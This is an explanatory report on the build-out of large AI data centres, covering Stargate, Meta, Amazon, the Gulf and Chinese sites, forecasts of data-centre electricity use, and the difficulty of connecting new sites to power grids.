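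On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, up from about 15% in November 2025. It misses many sites below 100 MW but is much less likely to miss a very large one. It mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024, and its coverage is weaker outside the United States. Satellite images can't show which AI developer is renting the chips.

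### Stargate

In January 2025 President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture led by OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese telecoms group SoftBank and the investment firm MGX, according to *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* (Jackson, 2025). The developer Crusoe had already been building Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, since mid-2024.

Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first was fully running in September 2025, the second in December 2025, and the next two in May 2026. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI counts the last two as operational from 1 November 2026, bringing the total to 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 GW of facility power. It extrapolated that date from Building 3, which looked about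 as complete in September 2025 as Building 8 did in March 2026, and which then needed roughly seven more months.

Buildings can look finished well before their chips are working. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power, counting four buildings as operational. Days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which meant that only two buildings were running, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW.

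The other American sites are much further behind. The table gives their planned facility power and Epoch AI's estimates from April 2026.

| Site | Planned power | Construction began | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | mid-2024 | late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | mid-2025 | late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | late 2025 | late 2028 |
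| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | mid-2025 | late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | early 2026 | late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | late 2025 | late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | late 2025 | unknown |

Abilene accounts for roughly 13% of the more than 9 GW planned in the United States. Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the announced $500 billion, based on a standard cost per gigawatt rather than the companies' accounts. All seven sites would cost less than $300 billion at the same $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, but around $500 billion at the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia has quoted. The announced sum is therefore plausible if later sites use more expensive chips.

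Some of the plans have changed. In September 2025 OpenAI said the Lordstown site was on track to operate in 2026 and that Lordstown and Milam County could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. By April 2026 no large data centre was under construction at Lordstown, which is mainly a factory for servers and other equipment, and Epoch AI did not expect Milam County to be complete until late 2028.

OpenAI also dropped an expansion of Abilene that would have brought the site to 2.1 GW. Microsoft took over the adjacent project, which Epoch AI puts at 900 MW and Lockwood, who keeps a public list of AI data centres, at 700 MW. The higher figure may be for the whole facility and the lower one for IT equipment alone. OpenAI said it would move the capacity to other locations, so its total planned capacity did not necessarily fall.

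If construction goes as planned, Stargate will have two of the largest AI data centres in 2030. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, lists the New Mexico site at 5.1 million H100-equivalents and the Shackelford County site at 4.6 million.

### Meta, Amazon and the Gulf

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, combines ordinary buildings, rented data centres and weatherproof tents, which are quicker to put up than buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimated in October 2026 that the site had 471 MW of IT power, and projected 1,022 MW for the third quarter of 2028.

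Here too, finished buildings were not always in use. Infrared drone footage from August 2026 showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents in a group of six, and none from the other two. The gas plant beside them was running at 69% of its capacity, close to the share of tents giving off heat. According to Epoch AI, 12 more tents in the north of the site looked complete but were not yet connected to their power plants.

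Hyperion, Meta's next large site, is in rural Louisiana. Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project and later raised its commitment to more than $50 billion and the planned IT capacity to 5 GW, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Investors outside Meta are paying for much of the first stage. Fortune (2026) reported that the utility Entergy plans ten gas power plants for the site, with a combined capacity of 7.5 GW, which would expand Louisiana's grid capacity by more than 30%.

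No part of Hyperion was operating in late November 2026. Satellite images from September show three complete buildings with most of their cooling in place, and six more at earlier stages. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the site will reach 1,117 MW at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW at the end of 2029, with both dates depending on when Entergy completes its power plants. In June it projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but it now projects 2.8 million at the end of 2028. The projected schedule has slipped by about a year.

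Amazon has kept closer to its plan in Indiana. Weise and Metz, in *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, describe seven data centres near New Carlisle on land that was an empty cornfield a year earlier. Amazon planned about 30 buildings using 2.2 GW, with all their chips connected as one machine. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects 1,925 MW of IT power by early 2028. At Amazon's usual ratio of facility power to IT power, that is about 2.3 GW for the whole site, close to the announced 2.2 GW.

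Anthropic uses the site, which runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In October 2026 the site had an estimated computing capacity of 818,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter less than Colossus 2, although it had more electrical power than Colossus 2. Trainium2 provides about two thirds as much peak compute per watt as the chips at Colossus 2.

The largest project in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW site that the local company G42 is building for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. It is part of a planned 5 GW campus, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the first 250,000 H100-equivalents would start operating at the beginning of December and that the site would reach 2 million by January 2028. Data centres in the Middle East have come under attack, which may make companies more reluctant to concentrate expensive chips there.

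### China's sites

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. It therefore has 18% of the power that Colossus 2 had in September 2026, but only 7% of the compute, which means Huawei's Ascend chips deliver about 40% as much peak compute per watt as the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2.

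Construction at Horinger has been slower as well. Work began in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025, followed by two more in May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is less than Colossus 1 had in February 2025. Horinger may not be the largest Chinese site, since Epoch AI puts Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei at about 130,000.

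Chinese companies are planning larger projects. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and that the whole project may eventually draw around a gigawatt. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that a 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100, so 160,000 of them would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about the same as Horinger's current capacity. DeepSeek plans to use the chips for inference, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

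The main obstacle is the supply of chips rather than electricity or buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows, but it also expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly threefold to ninefold.

### Announced, under construction and operating

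Announced capacity far exceeds what companies have built. Stargate's American sites, Hyperion, the campus in the United Arab Emirates and a project in Utah called Stratos have a combined announced capacity of about 28 GW. Epoch AI counted only Abilene's 1.2 GW of this as operational in November 2026. The total is rough, partly because Hyperion's figure is for IT power and most of the others are for facility power.

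Counts of capacity under construction also vary. The research firm BloombergNEF counts 23.1 GW at 831 sites, including 15.9 GW in the United States (Arnold, 2026, *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*). SemiAnalysis counts 60 GW (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026, *Datacenters 2027*).

| What the count includes | Date | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Operating: 96 AI data centres tracked by Epoch AI | November 2026 | 15.1 GW of IT power, 19.6 GW of facility power |
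| Under construction: all data centres, according to Arnold | September 2025 | 23.1 GW of IT power |
| Under construction, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | October 2026 | 60 GW |
| Announced: the four projects above | 2026 | about 28 GW |

The two construction counts are a year apart, but that explains only part of the gap. Builders started work on 3.8 GW in the third quarter of 2025, according to Arnold. Four more quarters at that rate would have added about 15 GW, even if nobody had finished anything. Construction starts have probably risen very steeply since then, and SemiAnalysis probably also counts more projects. SemiAnalysis reports record construction starts by American hyperscalers, and BloombergNEF thinks slow reporting made its latest quarter look weaker than it was.

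Some announced projects will never be built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports on "phantom" projects, whose developers request power without firm plans to build, and on a proposal in Ohio that Amazon shelved. Kiplinger reports that local opposition and lawsuits have delayed the start of Stratos, which would use 9 GW if fully built.

Paused data centre projects often resume at a larger scale. Meta stopped work on its building in Temple, Texas, in December 2022 to redesign it for AI, and Epoch AI estimates that three years later the site had computing power equivalent to 170,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. That site now has the largest planned capacity of any that Epoch AI tracks, at 2,263 MW of IT power by 2028.

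In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. By its estimates a year later, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene had done so, but Microsoft's site near Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus had not. Three out of five on time is fairly good for projects of this size, but it also means that totals of planned capacity based on owners' dates will usually be too high.

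Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect companies to add more than 50 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide in 2027, about as much as existed at the end of 2024. They had earlier forecast 43 GW. The investor Brad Gerstner called that too aggressive and suggested about 25 GW, which he described as a hunch.

SemiAnalysis has better evidence. Its report identifies 40 campuses where most of the buildings are over halfway done and already have cooling and electrical equipment outside. Those campuses have more than 24 GW due in 2027, which alone would nearly reach Gerstner's total, and hundreds of smaller sites are also at an advanced stage. Companies have signed almost $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases in 2026. SemiAnalysis says it allows for delays, such as one at Oracle's New Mexico site in April. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth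 with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to clients and does not publish its model. Outsiders therefore cannot check how large that allowance is.

Spending forecasts are another reason for caution. Epoch AI's cost model uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so 50 GW of AI data centres would cost about $1.9 trillion. Forecasts of the largest companies' capital spending in 2027 range from about $1 trillion to a little over $1.5 trillion. The capacity and spending forecasts could still be compatible, because smaller companies will pay for some of the capacity and not all of it will serve AI. Owners could also finish buildings in 2027 and fill them with chips later.

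Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor dies could replace buildings and power as the main limit on new compute in 2027 and 2028. In that case, 50 GW of new data centres would add less compute in 2027 than their power capacity could support, because some of the space would stand empty until the chips arrived.

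## From late 2024: how much electricity data centres use

During the 2010s, American data centres did more and more computing while their electricity use barely grew. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to better cooling, busier servers and machines that drew less power when idle. Companies also moved work from their own server rooms to large, efficient cloud sites. In-house data centres used more than 60% of server electricity in 2014, but about 10% by 2023.

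Much of that saving cannot be repeated. Few in-house servers are left to move, and better cooling can save little more. Cutting power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 2.0 to 1.5 reduces a site's electricity use by a quarter. Berkeley Lab put the average PUE of AI facilities at 1.145 in 2024, so removing all their overhead would save less than 13%.

AI then added servers that draw far more power. Smith and colleagues estimate that the United States had 16.3 million servers in 2018, almost none with AI chips, and 30.9 million by 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips. Newer chips do more calculations per watt-hour, but demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. Conventional servers also used more electricity in 2024 than in 2018, so AI was not the only cause of the increase.

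### Totals and projections

In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. That is a rise from 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) to between 325 and 580 TWh (Berkeley Lab, 2025). The figures cover all data centres except those that mine cryptocurrency, and AI servers account for only part of the total. The forecast changed how American utilities had to plan, because electricity demand had hardly grown for decades and many utilities had little recent experience of building for growth.

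The laboratory updated its estimates in June 2026. The new figures for 2023, 2025 and 2026 in the table are calculated from its growth rates.

| Year | December 2024 report | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | about 168 TWh |
| 2024 | none | 192 TWh |
| 2025 | none | about 234 TWh |
| 2026 | none | about 302 TWh |
| 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 464 TWh |
| 2030 | none | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |

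The first forecast has held up well. Electricity use in 2024 was at the low end of what it implied, because fewer GPUs had shipped than analysts first thought. But the new forecast for 2028 is near the middle of the old range. Data centres used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. Assuming total US use grows by about 2% a year, their share was about 5.6% in 2025 and will be about 7% in 2026.

The 2026 figure is a forecast from data that end in November 2025. It could be too low, because the largest technology companies have since raised their spending plans far above what analysts expected. But the forecast for total US electricity use suggests it could be too high. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects total use to rise by 2% in 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). That is about 83 TWh, of which data centres would account for 68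 TWh on Berkeley Lab's figures. This is possible, but it leaves little room for growth in manufacturing, which the EIA also expects.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% to 155 TWh, a figure that Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites from the IEA's full report. The 2024 figures below are calculated from these growth rates, and the 2030 split is based on the IEA's projection that use at AI-focused sites will triple.

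| Data centres worldwide | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, projected in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | about 103 TWh | 155 TWh | about 465 TWh |
| Other | about 311 TWh | about 330 TWh | about 485 TWh |
| All | about 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |

AI-focused sites accounted for nearly three quarters of the increase in data centres' electricity use in 2025, while use at other data centres grew by only about 6%. All data centres together used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI-focused ones about 0.5%. Ritchie puts the share for all data centres at about 5% in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia.

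The April projection of 950 TWh was almost the same as the 945 TWh the IEA had projected a year earlier, according to currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*. By November 2026 the figure was 1,000 TWh, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Even the higher figure implies a slowdown. Electricity use at AI-focused sites would triple in five years, growing about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If it kept growing at 50%, these sites alone would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030. The IEA expects shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections to prevent that.

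Ritchie reports that the IEA's high and low scenarios for 2030 are within about 100 TWh of its main projection, because data centres take years to build and much of the supply is already settled. That range looks too narrow. Berkeley Lab's range for the United States alone is more than 300 TWh wide, and its central figure of 649 TWh would be about two thirds of the IEA's April total for the world, whereas the American share in 2024 was a little under half. In early 2025 the IEA projected only about 430 TWh for the United States. The two organisations use similar methods, and Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers companies will buy.

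### Counting servers

Both sets of estimates start from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. Analysts work out how many are still running, multiply by the average power of each kind, and add storage and networking equipment. For servers, the calculation is:

electricity per year = servers in use × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

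Suppose an AI server draws 8 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle, and is busy 20% of the time. Its average power is 8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.2 kW, and it uses half of its electricity while idle. If it instead draws 3 kW when idle and is busy 30% of the time, its average power is 4.5 kW, about 40% more.

These two inputs affect Berkeley Lab's results more than any others it tested.

| Change in assumptions | US data centres' use in 2030 |
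|---|---|
| None (the central estimate) | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as TPUs | 664 TWh |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Higher idle power and utilisation for inference | 782 TWh |

Few measurements exist to settle how heavily servers are used or how much power they draw when idle. The 2024 report assumed that servers doing inference would use 40% of their computing capacity on average. The update cut this to 20% by 2030, after industry experts explained that owners must have enough servers for the busiest hours. Some experts thought that idle servers could draw half of their rated power. An engineer at a chip manufacturer supported the laboratory's original figure for idle power, 20%, but did not know whether data-centre operators change the settings.

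The shipment data are uncertain too. Like Epoch AI's chip counts, they rest largely on sales revenue. Recent forecasts for 2030 include fewer AI chips than earlier ones, in some cases only half as many, but forecast electricity use has not fallen in proportion because each chip is now larger and draws more power. The data also count every custom AI chip as being in the United States. Google runs some of its TPUs in Europe and Asia, so the American total is somewhat too high. In a conference talk, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025), Sarah Smith, one of the laboratory's researchers, said that forecasts three or four years ahead can draw on chip orders and construction already under way, but that longer ones are much more speculative, especially for a single area.

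### Observing sites

Guidi and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Harvard, instead started from buildings, using a commercial database to identify 675 hyperscale data centres in the United States. They checked the sites against maps and satellite images and kept the 403 whose floor area they could establish. The database listed the electrical capacity of 397 of these, and the team used a statistical model to estimate the other six from their size, climate and region.

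The average site had a capacity of 39.9 MW, including cooling. The researchers assumed that a site draws 58% of its capacity on average:

403 sites × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 TWh

The data centres counted used about 1.8% of US electricity from May 2024 to April 2025. Their total use ranges from 68 to 99 TWh for average loads of 48% to 70%. The 142 sites in Virginia used about a quarter of that total.

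This total is compatible with Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for 2024, because it leaves out smaller data centres and the 272 hyperscale sites that the team could not verify. The researchers estimate that they captured 56% to 82% of hyperscale use. They could not separate AI from other computing, so the 82 TWh covers both. They also did not measure any site's actual consumption, and the result depends directly on the 58%. Guidi says in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) that use could already be substantially higher. Most of the largest AI sites opened or expanded after the study period.

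The study also estimates that fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, assuming that data centres draw on each power plant in their region in proportion to its output. An earlier version put carbon dioxide emissions at about 45 million tonnes, but Edwards reports 25.7 million for the version published in November 2026. The lower figure fits the fuel mix better. Gas plants typically emit about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and coal plants about 1 kilogram, so generating 82 TWh with 38% gas and 15% coal would emit roughly 25 million tonnes.

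Epoch AI's count of AI data centres allows a rough check on the IEA's figure for AI. If the 15.1 GW of IT power at the sites it tracks runs about 46% of the world's AI compute, and the rest uses the same power per unit of compute, the total is about 33 GW. At 7.1 TWh a year per gigawatt, the figure in Epoch AI's cost model, AI would use about 233 TWh a year. The IEA's 155 TWh for 2025 would also reach about 233 TWh after another year of 50% growth. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because uncertainty about the share of compute that Epoch AI tracks puts the range at about 135 to 360 TWh.

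### Why utility forecasts run higher

Utilities base their demand forecasts largely on developers' requests for power, which add up to far more than data centres will use. One reason is that developers often approach several utilities before choosing a location. If a developer plans one data centre and asks three utilities for 500 MW each, the utilities' forecasts may together include 1,500 MW for a project that will need 500 MW at most. Smith and colleagues estimate that a data centre typically uses half of its connection on average, in which case this one would draw an average of 250 MW, a sixth of the total requested.

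Projects without firm plans add to the total. Sites that do open take time to fill with servers, and the IEA notes that many initially ask for larger connections than they need.

Utilities also have a financial reason to accept high forecasts, because many of them earn a regulated return on what they build. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that this profit model makes it harder to weed out speculative projects. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy proposed improving the data for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, by continuously tracking whether each project opens, shrinks, slips or is cancelled. It told the federal energy regulator that this would help assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers, according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large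 load costs*. The regulator has also approved a plan for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The register should make duplicates easier to find.

A utility's forecast can be high without being wrong, because a utility has to meet the highest demand of the year, whereas Berkeley Lab and the IEA estimate total energy. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for 2030 is an average of 74 GW, but at 50% utilisation it corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections. Multiplying those 148 GW by the hours in a year would give twice as much electricity as Berkeley Lab estimates.

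Forecasts of total demand can also distort estimates of data centres' share. Berkeley Lab's estimate that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, relies on a national forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which collects projections from utilities and grid operators. That forecast implies that total use will grow by 5% a year from 2024, to about 5,500 TWh, and that everything except data centres will use 24% more electricity. This seems unlikely, because the EIA expects total use to grow by 2% a year in 2026 and 2027. Some of the 24% increase is probably data-centre demand that utilities expect but Berkeley Lab does not. If total use grew by only 2% a year, 649 TWh would be about 14% of it.

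### Energy per query

A short question to a chatbot uses very little electricity. Google has reported a median of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a text query to Gemini, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has put the average for ChatGPT at about 0.34 Wh, though without publishing a method. A study from Microsoft, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for large models in efficient commercial use. It finds that some prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed less efficient conditions. Ostrovsky's figure for a 100-word prompt is higher, at 0.6 Wh, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

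An agent task uses far more electricity than a short question. The agent plans the task, uses other software and sends the results back to the model, so one request from a user becomes several long ones. In the tests that the IEA cites, agent tasks used from several watt-hours to tens of watt-hours in the GPUs alone. Ritchie assumes 50 Wh for a demanding task and doubles it to cover the rest of the data centre. At 100 Wh, one such task uses as much electricity as about 300 short questions. Someone who ran 24 of them in a day would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about 7% of daily US electricity use per person, including industrial and commercial use.

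The shift towards more demanding AI tasks helps to explain how total electricity use can rise while each task becomes more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as simple text. For example, if a text query falls from 0.3 Wh to 0.03 Wh, but 1% of requests become agent tasks that use 1,000 times as much (30 Wh each), the average request uses 0.33 Wh, slightly more than before. If the number of requests also triples, total electricity use more than triples. AI companies reported about three times as many active users over the past year.

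Text queries account for a small part of AI's electricity use. Ritchie calculates that 10 billion queries a day, at 1 Wh each (a high estimate), would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Training does not obviously account for the rest, since the final run for xAI's Grok 4 reportedly used only 0.31 TWh, although experiments and failed attempts use much more. Most of the remainder probably goes to idle servers and to AI inside other products, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and business software, but companies do not publish a breakdown.

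### The proposed US survey

On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual survey of every American data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒. The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. According to Voltgrid News, the agency says no existing source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use.

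The EIA first tested the idea in three voluntary pilot studies, which it began in March 2026 in Texas, in Washington state and around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies that run data centres (EIA, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had urged it to conduct a mandatory survey, and the Department of Energy (2026) confirmed in a letter to her that companies did not have to answer the pilots. Press reports in April described the national survey as mandatory, but Voltgrid News found no mention of this in the November notice. If answering is voluntary, the companies that decline could leave a large gap in the data, because a few companies own most of the capacity.

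The agency plans to collect the first data in 2027, covering the previous year, and to publish only combined totals. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice does not list the questions, so it is not yet clear whether the survey will separate AI servers from other computing.

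## From late 2024: getting power to new data centres

A country can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to power a new data centre, because the developer needs several hundred megawatts at one place by the date its building opens. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty delivering it to them. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. For half of 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused. But capacity that is idle on a spring night is already in use on the hottest evening of the year, and a distant power plant can't supply a data centre if the lines between them are full.

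Companies could build where power is plentiful, but they also want fibre links, workers and suitable land. According to Kauf's IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Data centres therefore strain some regions' power systems much more than others. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided each region's projected data-centre demand in 2030 by its generation capacity. The ratio approaches 0.5 in Ireland and exceeds 0.25 in Oregon, but stays below 0.10 in Texas. A low ratio doesn't guarantee enough power, because it leaves out power lines and the timing of demand. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, forecasts a power shortage in the summer of 2028.

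### From application to live power

The developer first applies to the utility or grid operator for a given number of megawatts at a specific site. Operators have traditionally handled requests in order of arrival, which encourages speculative applications. In October 2025, developers were seeking to connect 143.5 GW of data centres to the Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Britain began ranking projects by readiness in 2025, and Germany and Texas followed in 2026, according to Song and colleagues. The Netherlands now puts housing, hospitals, schools and defence first.

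Engineers then simulate the hour of highest demand, with the data centre drawing full power, to find lines and transformers that would overheat. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW and already carries 800 MW at the annual peak. A 500 MW data centre fails the test, even if the line carries less than 500 MW for most of the year.

The operator estimates the cost of the necessary upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. If the developer withdraws, the operator may have to repeat its studies of later projects that relied on the same upgrades. Power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue. For plants that signed connection agreements in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months, before any construction on the grid had begun.

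After the agreement, the utility builds the upgrades. New transmission lines need land and permits, so this is often the slowest stage. The site's substation also needs transformers, and circuit breakers to isolate faults. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites a federal advisory council's finding that the wait for a transformer had risen from under a year in 2020 to between two and five years in 2024, while prices had risen by 80%. The wait for high-voltage circuit breakers was almost three years at the end of 2023. A more recent IEA figure for transformers, cited by currentclimatedp, is two to three years. A developer willing to risk the money can save time by ordering this equipment before the utility approves the connection.

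Finally, the utility tests and energises the substation, and the data centre raises its load in steps. Problems in these tests can cause further delay.

Song and colleagues compare typical waits, from planning to connection, in the main data-centre regions.

| Region | Wait | Data centres operating | Data centres planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 years | 0.85 GW | 0.25 GW |
| Virginia | 7 years | 11.3 GW | 37.5 GW |
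| Dallas | 2.5 years | 1.8 GW | 10 GW |

A data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, so a grid connection in Dallas could be ready at about the same time as the building. In Virginia, if construction began on the day of the application for a connection, the finished building would lack its full power supply for four to five and a half years. Amsterdam has paused new projects.

Building a power plant for a data centre doesn't avoid the delay if the plant also needs a grid connection. American power projects that opened in 2025 had taken a median of five years from their connection request (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Developers have therefore looked for ways to start with little or no power from the grid, or to persuade the utility to connect them before it has finished the upgrades.

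### Onsite gas

xAI showed how much time gas turbines can save. When its Memphis data centre opened in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI installed 422 MW of turbines and ran partly on its own power for months, until the utility had upgraded the connection. Works in Progress considers this a temporary solution, because grid power is more reliable and on average cheaper.

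The turbines also polluted the air in a city that already had a smog problem. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably more than any other industrial site in the area. xAI had started them without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. Tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the tests lasted only two days and did not include ozone.

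Few companies can now quickly repeat what xAI did. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives a delivery time of five to seven years for new orders. A large turbine ordered today may therefore arrive later than a grid connection in Dallas, and no earlier than many grid connections in Virginia. Smaller turbines and engines can arrive sooner, but they usually burn more gas for each unit of electricity.

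A data centre without a grid connection also needs spare generating capacity. The IEA estimates that owners have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than the site needs to supply it reliably. For example, a site that needs 1,000 MW could run on four 250 MW turbines, but adding a fifth to cover breakdowns and a sixth to cover maintenance brings the total to 1,500 MW, or 50% more than it uses. On a public grid, many customers share the cost of such reserves.

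Work has not started on most of the planned projects. Kauf puts the total capacity of planned onsite gas projects in the United States at 47 GW, and satellite images show that owners have started clearing land or building at about one fifth of the projects. Currentclimatedp puts onsite power of all kinds at 70 GW, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction.

The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that is the capacity of the plants, they could serve a load of only 9 to 21 GW because of overbuilding. The IEA also doubts that onsite gas will be faster than the grid for data centres in general, because turbines are in short supply, and finds that most operators would prefer a grid connection.

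### Power swings and batteries

AI data centres are harder to supply with power than ordinary ones because their demand can change by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The chips in a training run all pause to combine their results after each step, so their power use falls and rises together. In an ordinary data centre, thousands of unrelated tasks start and stop at different times, so the changes in their power use largely cancel out.

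A power system has to match supply and demand continuously. When a large load suddenly drops, generators speed up, and when it returns, they slow down. A gas turbine cannot change its output fast enough to follow such swings, and trying to do so wears it out. Some grid operators limit how fast a large customer may change its demand. Alberta's limit is 10 MW a minute, so a 1 GW site would have to spread a 500 MW change over 50 minutes, although its chips can make that change in a second.

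Batteries can absorb the difference by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume, so the grid or the turbine supplies something close to the average. This takes a lot of power but little energy, since covering a 500 MW swing for ten seconds uses only about 1.4 megawatt-hours (MWh). Operators can also give the chips pointless calculations to do during the pauses, which steadies the load but wastes electricity.

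A grid fault can cause a larger and more dangerous drop in demand, because many data centres switch to their backup supply at the same moment if the voltage dips briefly. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in northern Virginia disconnected this way, which left the grid with too much generation. The Texas grid operator now requires large customers to stay connected through brief voltage dips. PJM, whose grid includes Virginia, had no such requirement when Song and colleagues compared the rules in 2026.

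The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Those batteries could also help the grid at times of high demand, but only if owners buy enough storage. Supplying a 1 GW site for three hours takes 3,000 MWh, about 2,000 times as much as the ten-second swing requires.

### Solar and nuclear power

Solar panels and batteries are the quickest power sources to build in large numbers. Peak solar output on the Texas grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, and batteries there went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. But these contracts mostly match a company's electricity use over a year, and do not connect a site to the grid or supply it with power at night.

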